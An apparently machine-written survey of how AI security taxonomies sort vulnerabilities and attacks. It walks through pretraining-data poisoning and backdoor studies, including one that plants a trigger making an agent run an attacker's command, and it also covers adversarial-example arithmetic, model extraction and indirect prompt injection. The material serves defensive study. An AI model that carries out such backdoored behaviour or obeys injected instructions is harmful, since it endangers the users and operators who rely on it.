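# Classifying AI vulnerabilities (data, model, environment) and attacks (physical, digital, social engineering)

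## What the two groupings sort, and how to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) security is the study of how attackers make AI systems fail or leak information, and how defenders can stop them. Much of the field's work begins with classification, because defenders need to know which weaknesses to look for and which attacks to expect. One grouping sorts vulnerabilities by whether they lie in the data, the model, or the environment around the model. Another sorts attacks by whether the attacker uses physical means, digital means, or social engineering, which means deceiving or persuading someone to act against their own or their organisation's interest.

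### Training and deployment

Most current AI systems rest on machine learning. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but they produce a machine-learning system indirectly, by training it. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) describes training from the standpoint of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. A developer picks example data, an untrained model and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the model over many rounds until it performs well enough. The developer then checks the result on separate test data. Deployment begins when the model is used on inputs that were not among its examples.

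In *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write the model as a function *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the parameters, the numbers learned in training. When the training examples come with correct answers, as is common, the algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the difference between those answers and the model's outputs. After deployment θ usually stays fixed, but some systems keep learning while in use. An attacker can gradually shift such a model through the inputs they send, as Papernot and colleagues report from spam filtering and network intrusion detection.

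### Vulnerability, attack and harm

One example is a driverless delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries groceries along the pavement. A camera photographs the crossing ahead, a model classifies the pedestrian signal as "walk" or "wait", and a control program moves the robot or keeps it still. The robot also has a stored map, a radio link to the company's servers, and a human operator who can take over remotely.

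Suppose the model misclassifies a "wait" signal whenever a certain pattern of stickers covers one corner of it. This flaw is a vulnerability, a property of the system that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone has done so. If someone learns of the flaw and puts the stickers on a signal to try to send the robot into traffic, that is an attack, a deliberate act that exploits one or more vulnerabilities. If a cyclist swerves and breaks a wrist, the broken wrist is the harm.

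Any of these can occur without the next. The sticker flaw may remain in the model for years before anyone finds it. An attack may cause no harm because the robot's range sensor detects a van and the brakes lock. Harm can also occur without an attack. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that these machines too often get the rules of the road or the pavement wrong, without anyone tampering with them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) left such accidents out of its first draft taxonomy of the field. In that draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) count design flaws and biased data as unintentional factors that may do damage but are not attacks.

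The older *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines an attack more narrowly, as a series of intentional steps towards a result that the system's owner or administrator has not authorised. By that definition, testers whom the company hires to put stickers on a signal are not attacking the robot, even though the stickers, the misclassification and the vulnerability are the same as in an attack.

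Harm is also worth separating from attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists attacks and their impacts separately because one technique can serve several goals. The stickers might cause a crash, delay a competitor's deliveries, or lure the robot across the street to a waiting thief. Tabassi and colleagues add that consequences depend on the defences as much as on the attack, and may differ from what the attacker wanted.

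### Where the weakness lies, and how the attacker reaches it

A data-based vulnerability arises from the data a system learns from or looks up. If the robot's makers train on photographs from a public collection, an attacker can add a small yellow dot to pictures of "wait" signals, label them "walk" and upload them. The trained model then has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Berghoff and colleagues point out that testers seldom catch this because natural images almost never contain the trigger, so the model's accuracy on test data hardly changes.

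A model-based vulnerability lies in the function the model has learned, even if its data were clean. The standard illustration is the adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. Papernot and colleagues cite a fast method by Goodfellow and others for making such inputs, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. A handwritten-digit classifier had been trained without tampering and was nearly as accurate as the best of its day, but it misclassified 89.4% of the images the method produced.

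Environmental vulnerabilities lie in what surrounds the model: sensors, scenery, software, hardware, connected tools and content, or people. In August 2026, for example, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how to take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). An attacker who can control the robot this way doesn't need to fool a model.

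In Papernot and colleagues' notation, poisoned training data cause harm by changing the parameters θ, a model-based weakness is a feature of *h*<sub>θ</sub>, and the environment is whatever produces the input *x* or acts on the output. The fit is imperfect. The robot's map counts as data because the system looks things up in it, but a false entry would reach the model as part of *x*.

The environment is the broadest of the three categories. Many of the weaknesses in it are what Berghoff and colleagues call classical vulnerabilities, which are found in any computer system, as opposed to those specific to AI. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes a similar division and notes that a conventional flaw can let an attacker in to exploit an AI-based one, and that an AI-based flaw can make a conventional break-in worse. But the environment also includes things that software engineers don't maintain,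 such as street furniture and a tired operator.

Attacks are grouped separately, by the channel the attacker uses. A physical attack changes objects, signals or equipment in the physical world, such as by putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign (Belfer Center, 2019). A digital attack goes through files, text, network access or software. For images, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes physical attacks, which alter what is in front of the camera, from digital attacks, which alter the picture after capture.

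*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a social engineering scenario. Jackie manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees to be hack-proof. Attackers infer from her online profile that she likes model trains and show her an advertisement for a sale nearby. She asks for the brochure and opens it. Malware in the brochure steals her password the next time she logs in to the robot's console, and whoever buys the password can control the robot.

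So the groupings answer different questions, namely what is weak and how the attacker reaches it, and one attack receives a label from each. For the delivery robot every combination is at least conceivable:

| Vulnerability | Physical channel | Digital channel | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-based | Put up false signals on streets where the company gathers training photographs | Upload mislabelled pictures to a public collection | Talk a labelling contractor into following false instructions |
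| Model-based | Stick a misleading pattern on a real signal | Alter the image file on its way from camera to model | Pose as a customer and get an engineer to run a doctored test image |
| Environmental | Dazzle the camera with a lamp | Take over the robot through its radio software | Trick the operator into giving up a password |

Some of these are far-fetched, and attackers will not use all nine boxes equally. But the table does show that a label from one grouping does not determine the label from the other. An experiment supports this for the middle row. Kurakin and others, whose work Papernot and colleagues summarise, printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts, and found that an object-recognition model still misclassified them, so the same weakness could be attacked both digitally and physically.

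Longer attacks need more than one channel label. Jackie's attackers use persuasion to get the brochure opened and software to steal the password. Howard and Longstaff had met this problem with ordinary computers, where real intruders combine methods. Since an attack is a series of steps, it makes sense to label each one.

### The channel of an attack and the domain of its harm

Two of the channel names, "digital" and "physical", also appear in a well-known scheme by Brundage and colleagues, which divides threats into those to digital, physical and political security. Digital threats compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. Physical threats are attacks in the physical world on people or infrastructure. Political threats damage a society's ability to hold truthful and free debate and to make fair policy. The scheme mainly sorts threats by what they harm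 and leaves open how the attacker got in.

An attack's channel can differ from the kind of harm it does. For example, an attacker could do physical harm through a digital channel by using the delivery robot's radio link to send it into a crowd. Opening the lid and plugging in a device to copy customers' addresses is a physical attack that harms digital security. Brundage and colleagues note that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and their first example of overlap is hacking that ends in physical injury. They put social engineering under digital security because it usually threatens a computer system, whereas a grouping by channel needs a separate category for it.

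Their report also covers attacks that use AI systems without targeting them. In another of its scenarios, assassins buy an ordinary cleaning robot for cash, hide a bomb in it, and let it roll up to a finance minister. The harm is physical, but the killing does not depend on making the robot's model misbehave. The two groupings cover only attacks on AI systems, so this one falls outside them.

### Where the groupings come from

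Classifying weaknesses separately from the means of attack predates modern machine learning. Howard and Longstaff divided an attack on a computer into five parts: a tool, the vulnerability it exploits, an action, the target of that action and the unauthorised result. They grouped tools by channel, including physical attack, "information exchange" (their heading for social engineering) and several kinds of command and program. They grouped vulnerabilities by type of weakness, as errors of design, implementation or configuration.

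Papernot and colleagues described the attack surface of a machine-learning system, meaning the parts an attacker can get at, as a pipeline. Sensors or data stores supply the input, software processes it in digital form, the model produces an output, and something acts on that output. In their driving example, a camera image becomes pixels, the model outputs "stop sign" and the car stops. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the same pipeline and adds that an attacker can change any stage directly or by changing an earlier one. A sticker on the sign can therefore change the model's output, just as altering the image file can.

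In NISTIR 8269, a NIST draft from October 2019, Tabassi and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen surveys, including Papernot and colleagues', and reduced the pipeline to a list of three targets of attack: the physical domain of sensors and output actions, the digital representation of the input, and the model. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of its current taxonomy, but *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (Polemi, Praça and colleagues, 2024) still presents the three targets as the traditional way to divide up the technical threats.

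The draft's list is an early form of both groupings but matches neither. Its "physical" and "digital" are close to being channels, while its "model" is a place where a weakness lies. It puts training data under a different heading, techniques, and does not include social engineering among the targets. Some surveys have categories closer to data, model and environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) sorts vulnerabilities by data, algorithms and systems. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), on robots and other machines with bodies, has data-centric attacks, model-centric attacks, and attacks on systems and infrastructure. The six categories look like a condensed version of these shared ideas, and no single paper stands out as their origin.

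### Four tests and a deciding question

No rival scheme has become standard either. Ordinary software has CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws, and CWE, a list of the types of weakness behind them, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no comparably accepted standard for AI weaknesses. Anyone choosing a scheme therefore has to judge it on its merits.

Howard and Longstaff, following a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso, ask that categories be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Acceptance can wait, given the state of the field, and "unambiguous" and "repeatable" mean nearly the same thing. That leaves four tests: the categories should not overlap, they should leave nothing out, different people should apply them the same way, and they should be useful, meaning they give some insight into the subject.

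Most of the schemes that Howard and Longstaff reviewed failed at least one criterion. Plain lists of attack names overlap, since a virus may contain a logic bomb (code that lies dormant until some condition triggers it). A scheme that sorted attacks by result, into corruption, leakage and denial of service, covered almost every attack but told its users very little. The data, model and environment grouping risks the same problem, because a category as wide as "environment" can include so much that the label is hard to learn from. Howard and Longstaff wrote that a taxonomy approximates reality, and that even a satisfactory one will fall short somewhere.

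Their own list of tools had overlapping categories, since a toolkit contains programs and an intruder starts a program with a command. They resolved this with a rule to use the most sophisticated category that applies. The corresponding rule for vulnerabilities is to ask which single change would have stopped the attack. Removing the mislabelled pictures would have stopped the yellow-dot attack, so that vulnerability is data-based. If no training pictures were mislabelled and the sticker pattern still works, the learned function has to change, so the vulnerability is model-based. Repairing the Bluetooth software would have stopped the takeover of the humanoid robot without any change to its data or models, so that vulnerability is environment-based.

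The question should count only changes to the system that leave it able to do its job. Arresting the attacker or leaving the robot in its shed would stop an attack, but neither helps locate the system's weaknesses. Several changes may still qualify. Howard and Longstaff thought of an attack as a chain that a defender can break at any link, and Jackie's employer could have broken the chain in her case by patching the program that opened the brochure or by asking for a second proof of identity at login. Both changes are environmental, so the attack still gets one label. If two changes in different categories would each have been enough, the attack gets two vulnerability labels, and the more often that happens, the worse the grouping does on the test of overlap.

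## The case for sorting vulnerabilities by data, model and environment

The best reason to sort vulnerabilities by location is that the data, the model and the environment usually have different owners, are exposed to attackers at different times, and need different fixes. Someone who knows where a vulnerability is therefore knows roughly whom to contact and what kind of fix to request.

Suppose the delivery robot rolls into the road while the signal shows "wait". The cause may be mislabelled training pictures, stickers on the signal or a takeover through the radio software. A scheme that sorted attacks by result would group all three together, even though patching the radio software would not correct the mislabelled pictures and would be a job for different staff.

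The attacks also differ in timing. An attacker must add the mislabelled pictures to the collection before training, perhaps a year before the robot reaches the street. Stickers work whenever the robot is running, and the radio takeover works until the company installs a patch. So the company has to check its data before training, test the model before release, and keep patching afterwards.

The case for sorting vulnerabilities by data, model and environment is weaker when two of these share an owner or a fix. This happens, but less often than one might expect from the overlaps between published schemes.

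### Surveys with similar levels

*Trustworthy AI* uses similar reasoning to reach its data, algorithm and system levels. It follows an AI product from data preparation through algorithm design and development to deployment and monitoring, and matches defences to each stage, such as cleaning the data early on and watching for anomalies later. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, use five levels: data, software, storage, system (meaning servers and other hardware) and network. All but the data level would count as environment here. *Securing AI Systems* describes a survey by Yao and others that uses only two categories, "AI-inherent" and "non-AI-inherent".

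The categories are less alike than their names. At its data level, *Trustworthy AI* discusses changing conditions that involve no attacker, such as a car trained on sunny roads that then has to drive at night in the rain. It puts poisoning, adversarial examples and model stealing at the algorithm level. Foundjem and colleagues put the same three attacks at the data level, because they count models and their parameters as data assets, along with datasets and passwords. The categories therefore do poorly on the test of whether different people apply them in the same way.

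Asking who can fix a vulnerability settles most of the disagreement about how to classify it. The people who assemble a training set can stop a poisoning attack by removing the bad documents. They can do very little about stickers on a traffic signal, or about a customer who copies a model by querying it, because both attacks work on models trained on perfectly clean data. So it makes sense to file poisoning under data and the other two under model, whatever the levels are called in the surveys.

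### How poisoned data gets into a model

To poison a language model, an attacker writes text that pairs a trigger with the behaviour they want, and puts it on a web page. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the page. The developer's software extracts the text and filters out pages that look like junk. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to better predict the remaining text, including the attacker's. When someone enters the trigger months later, the model produces the behaviour.

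For years researchers mostly took the early steps of an attack for granted. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that a large literature assumed attackers could alter the training data, and they set out to check whether that was true.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on such a list has to download the pictures. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of entries. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled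 at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

Wikipedia had a different weakness. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the official snapshots of the site go through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before the snapshot reached it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after moderators reverted it on the site.

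These prices are now out of date. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks. The maintainer publishes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and the downloading program discards any picture whose fingerprint has changed. This stops someone who buys an expired domain from substituting other pictures. But it also discards pictures that a website has only resized or re-encoded, and it doesn't catch pictures that were malicious when the maintainer first listed them.

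A more recent study looks at a cheaper route that needs no purchase at all, namely public comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate the chance that a comment planted on a web page ends up in a training set. They multiply three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

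"Injectable" means that the attacker can add text to the page, "captured" that the text survives the crawler's conversion to plain text, and "not filtered" that the page then passes the developer's quality checks. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 crawled pages and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with planted text in stored copies of the pages. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. Far fewer pages passed the filters. 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

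That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a recent training corpus. The figure may be an overestimate, since Graf and colleagues treated every page with comments as open to the attacker, and many sites have logins or moderators. They also used the method to rule out online advertisements as a route, because they found that the advert's text doesn't appear in the crawler's output.

This breakdown complicates the claim that data has one owner. Site owners decide who can comment, crawling organisations decide what to copy, and AI developers decide what to keep. But only the developer sees the assembled training set and can refuse to use part of it, so the developer is the most important owner for repair.

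### How much poison an attack needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are in fact harder to poison in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

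They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

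Success was easy to measure because gibberish has very high perplexity, a number that grows as text becomes harder to predict. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 per parameter), so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times higher, but the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger model sees more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also needs fewer examples to learn, and that these two effects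 offset each other.

Combined with the comment-section estimate, this suggests that an attacker would have to comment on roughly 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set, since each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage that. However, the two experiments used different poison. The planted comments were much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, averaging 37.5 words, so 250 comments may not be enough.

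It's also unclear how far the figure of 250 applies to more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested mainly gibberish and a switch from English to German, and they did not check whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only this early stage, and then continued with the later training on clean data.

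The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as a note about a software fix, that presented a link between a certain trigger and a certain command as fact. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might type without the attacker's help. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into text the agent read. The poisoned agents behaved normally on clean test prompts and matched unpoisoned models on ability tests.

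But 0.1% of that corpus was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the rare string, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So a few hundred documents seem to be enough to teach a simple triggered response, but a backdoor that runs commands reliably seems to take far more. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor, because a popular agent handles many requests.

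The evidence on model size conflicts. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, vulnerability rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a milder effect, a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After later training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while their larger ones kept under 15%. The type of behaviour planted may explain the difference, since a fixed command linked to a trigger is easier to store separately than a general leaning. However, neither team tested models near the size of today's leading systems.

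An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models become at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of the training data is random corruption. They found an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C ε<sup>a</sup>

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it trains. Here the fraction matters and the raw count doesn't. The exponent is interesting too. If the training objective varies smoothly with ε, a little poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near its best point the error curve is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so the damage should grow as ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues trace this to rare but informative examples, which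 a learner can't exploit fully without also giving poison more influence, although for real language models they offer this only as a hypothesis.

The constant count is the more worrying result for defenders. If 250 surviving documents are enough and the attacker plants 1,000, a filter has to catch more than 75% of them. If the attacker plants 25,000, it has to catch more than 99%, and the defender doesn't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall. They think it more practical to watch what the deployed agent does, by running it in a sealed-off part of the computer, giving it few permissions, and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

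This is a problem for the idea that each place has its own repair, because those are changes to the environment. A poisoned agent gets two labels, data and environment, under the rule of asking which single change would have stopped the attack. But limiting an agent's commands protects only one installation and leaves the backdoor in every other copy of the model. It also doesn't stop poison that affects only what the model says, such as a preference for Boeing. Cleaning the data before training would prevent all of these problems, if anyone could do it well enough.

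### Adversarial examples

Training a model and attacking it with an adversarial example are mirror images. Training changes the parameters θ to make the error smaller, and the attacker leaves θ alone and changes the input *x* to make it larger. The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced and used to fool the handwritten-digit classifier, does this in one step:

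x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y))

*J* is the error the model makes on input *x* when the right answer is *y*. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> *J* is a list with one number for each pixel, showing how fast the error would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, +1 or −1. Here ε is the amount each pixel changes, whereas above it was the poisoned fraction.

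To see why tiny changes can be enough, suppose the robot's signal reader is a simple linear model that takes 1,000 pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.3 or −0.3, adds up the results, and outputs "wait" if the total is positive and "walk" if it is negative. For one photograph of a "wait" signal, the total is +2.

The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, assuming no pixel is already at the end of its range. Each change lowers the score by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, so 1,000 changes lower it by 3, from +2 to −1, and the model outputs "walk". No pixel has changed by more than one hundredth of its range, and a person would probably not notice the difference.

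If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.1. The attack is some thirty times stronger because all its changes push the score in the same direction. With only 10 pixels and the same weights, the attacker could shift the score by just 0.03. In general, the attack shifts the score by ε times the number of inputs times their average absolute weight. As *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) summarises the argument, even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

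Modern models are not linear, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. It offers as evidence the success of its method, which takes little computation. The method worked very well. When the handwritten-digit classifier got the altered images wrong, its average confidence was 97.6%.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured exactly how networks behave along the line from a normal input to its adversarial version. The networks were markedly less linear in that direction than in random ones, whereas the explanation predicts that the output changes at a steady rate along the line. Halder and colleagues list several competing explanations, including the shape of the boundary between classes, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces,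 and features that predict well but break easily. The arithmetic of the worked example is exact for linear models and shows how small changes add up, but it seems to explain only part of why deep networks are vulnerable.

A separate model category can still be justified despite this dispute, because the repair is to train the model differently whatever the cause. The usual approach is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training set. *Trustworthy AI* reports that this may reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, although it also cites work in which models that withstand small changes generalise better. The effect on accuracy seems to depend on the task and the method.

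Adversarial examples also differ in timing, because they target the finished model. An attacker needs no access to the developer's data or computers. Anyone who can give the model an input can try one, either by altering a file or by altering the scene with adversarial objects such as the stickers.

### Model extraction

An outsider usually doesn't know a model's weights, and so can't compute the gradient. One way around this is model extraction, which means querying the model to copy its behaviour or parameters.

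The linear signal reader is again the easiest case. Suppose the company offers it as an online service that returns the score for any picture. The attacker sends a picture in which one pixel has brightness 1 and all the others have brightness 0. The returned score is that pixel's weight. After 1,000 queries, one for each pixel, the attacker has an exact copy of the model and knows whether to brighten or darken each pixel in the attack above. If the service returns only "wait" or "walk", each answer reveals less, so the attacker needs more queries.

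The parameters of larger models are harder to recover exactly, so an attacker will usually settle for an imitation. Foundjem and colleagues describe how the attacker queries the model repeatedly, records the answers, and trains a substitute on them until its predictions resemble the original's. The owner then loses the advantage of having the only copy. *Trustworthy AI* adds that the substitute is useful for making adversarial examples, since the attacker can compute gradients on it and try the resulting examples on the original.

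Extraction belongs in the model category because it works even if the data are clean and the software has no bugs. Any model's useful answers also reveal something about the model. But most of the practical fixes are in the software that serves the model. A company can limit how many queries each customer makes, or return a label instead of a precise score. Query limits inconvenience heavy users and may not stop an attacker with many accounts, and returning only labels makes the service less useful to everyone. Of the main model-based attacks, extraction fits the argument from ownership least well, since the people who train a model may not run the service.

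An attacker can also obtain a model without using its answers. *Securing AI Systems* matches Rowhammer to the entry for model extraction when comparing its list with NIST's. Rowhammer attacks memory chips by repeatedly accessing some cells to disturb the neighbouring ones. An attacker who uses it to obtain a model's parameters is exploiting hardware, so the vulnerability is environmental even though the loss is the same.

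### Four senses of "environment"

Environment is the hardest of the three categories to justify, because writers use the word for different things. Even "outside the model" and "outside the system" are easy to confuse. *Securing AI Systems* uses "training environment" and "operation environment" for the set-ups in which people build and run the model. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* separates external vulnerabilities, including changing surroundings, physical tampering and network attacks, from internal ones such as failing sensors and software bugs. It puts cases that involve both under a separate heading, with the example of a cyber attack that exploits a software flaw. But nearly every break-in involves an outside attacker exploiting an internal flaw, so the distinction between external and internal doesn't sort attacks very well.

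It is more useful to divide the environment by who looks after it. On that basis the word has four main senses.

The first is the physical surroundings and the sensors that observe them. The robot depends on street lighting, a readable signal and a camera that records the scene accurately. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* describes how someone hijacked a civilian drone with false GPS signals, so that its navigation system worked correctly but used the wrong position. *Trustworthy AI* notes that even without an attacker, a self-driving car's lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, may pick up beams from other cars. The manufacturer can choose better sensors and compare different kinds of readings, for example by checking the GPS position against the camera image. This helps less if an attacker can mislead both sensors, and the manufacturer cannot control the street.

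"Environment" can also mean software and hardware, the sense most familiar to security staff. This includes operating systems, chips, networks, passwords and the many packages that programmers download to build AI products. The weaknesses can be simple. *Trustworthy AI* mentions that a very high-resolution picture might make an image recognition system hang.

"Environment" can also mean the tools and content that a model connects to, such as web pages, emails, databases and programs it can run. These matter most for agents. A web page may contain hostile instructions, which is the basis of indirect prompt injection, and a connected tool can carry out a harmful action based on a bad output. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* points out that language models in robots often produce structured commands for a separate control program to carry out, and that attackers could manipulate those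 commands. The company that deploys the agent doesn't write the web pages, but it decides what the agent can read and do.

Finally, the environment includes the system's operators, maintainers, labellers and users. Their employers can train them and require a second person's approval for risky steps. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get data for later training from outside contractors, and that attackers could get hired as contractors. A weakness in the human environment would then lead to a weakness in the data.

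The label "environmental" becomes useful to a defender once one of these senses is attached to it.

### A compromised component: LiteLLM in 2026

The software sense has the best-documented recent cases. LiteLLM is a free program that many companies put between their applications and language models so that the same code can work with models from different suppliers. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the developers later explained how it happened.

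On 27 May someone on the team accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token that let the agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The agents needed only limited rights, but the token belonged to the organisation owner's account and gave access to everything. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers.

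A LiteLLM release normally needed an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week the team had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker redirected the release system to a lookalike copy of the code, under the name "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", then used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it.

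Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM appeared at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23, so it was available for about an hour and 40 minutes. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes malware that stole credentials through Python startup hooks, which run code automatically whenever Python starts.

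This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers had published two malicious versions that stole credentials and opened a way into the affected systems. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes that attack to a group called TeamPCP. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a warning for users at the Turkish university, reports that LiteLLM's developers believed the attack had started with Trivy, a tool they used to scan their software for security problems. The March attack spared customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image, which fixed the exact version of every package it used, but in October the attacker's release went out as official images too.

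The problem affects more than one project. In November 2026, attackers hijacked the official package for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and released two versions containing login-stealing malware in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

The October case supports the grouping. Cancelling the key in May would have stopped that attack, and a token with narrower rights or the office device most likely would have too. These are all changes to the environment. Work on training data or model robustness would not have helped, so a security team that thought of AI risk mainly as adversarial examples and poisoning would have focused on the wrong defenses.

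The LiteLLM attack is a less clear example of ownership because responsibility was divided. LiteLLM's developers controlled the key and the release rule, PyPI controlled the download, and the companies that installed the package had to find out whether they had lost passwords. The failure involved people as well as software, since someone decided to relax the approval rule under time pressure. An attack on the environment can require several owners to act, and the company harmed may not be the one that could have prevented it.

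### Owners, defences and limits

The table lists who is best able to fix vulnerabilities in the data, model and environment, and where the usual fix for each falls short. "Environment" needs a separate row for each meaning of the term.

| Place | Who can repair it | Typical defence | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer who assembles the training set | Fingerprint checks on downloaded files; filters for planted text | Carlini and colleagues note that the checks also reject harmless edits; Hu and colleagues think filters would have to catch nearly everything |
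| Model, when altered inputs fool it | The team that trains the model | Adversarial training | *Trustworthy AI* reports that it may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Model, when queries can copy it | The company that runs the service | Caps on queries; less detailed answers | Honest customers get a worse service, and an attacker may use many accounts |
| Environment: surroundings and sensors | The manufacturer and the operator | Comparing several sensors | An attacker may mislead more than one, and nobody in the company controls the street |
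| Environment: software and hardware | The package's maintainers and the companies that install it | Security scans; fixed package versions; narrow access rights | LiteLLM's developers traced the March compromise to their own scanning tool |
| Environment: connected tools and content | The company that deploys the agent | Sealed-off computers, few permissions, human confirmation | Strict limits also block useful work, and they leave a poisoned model as it was |
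| Environment: people | Their employer | Training; approval by a second person | LiteLLM's team relaxed its approval rule to release fixes faster, and stolen tokens then met the weaker one |

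## The case for sorting attacks by physical, digital and social engineering channels

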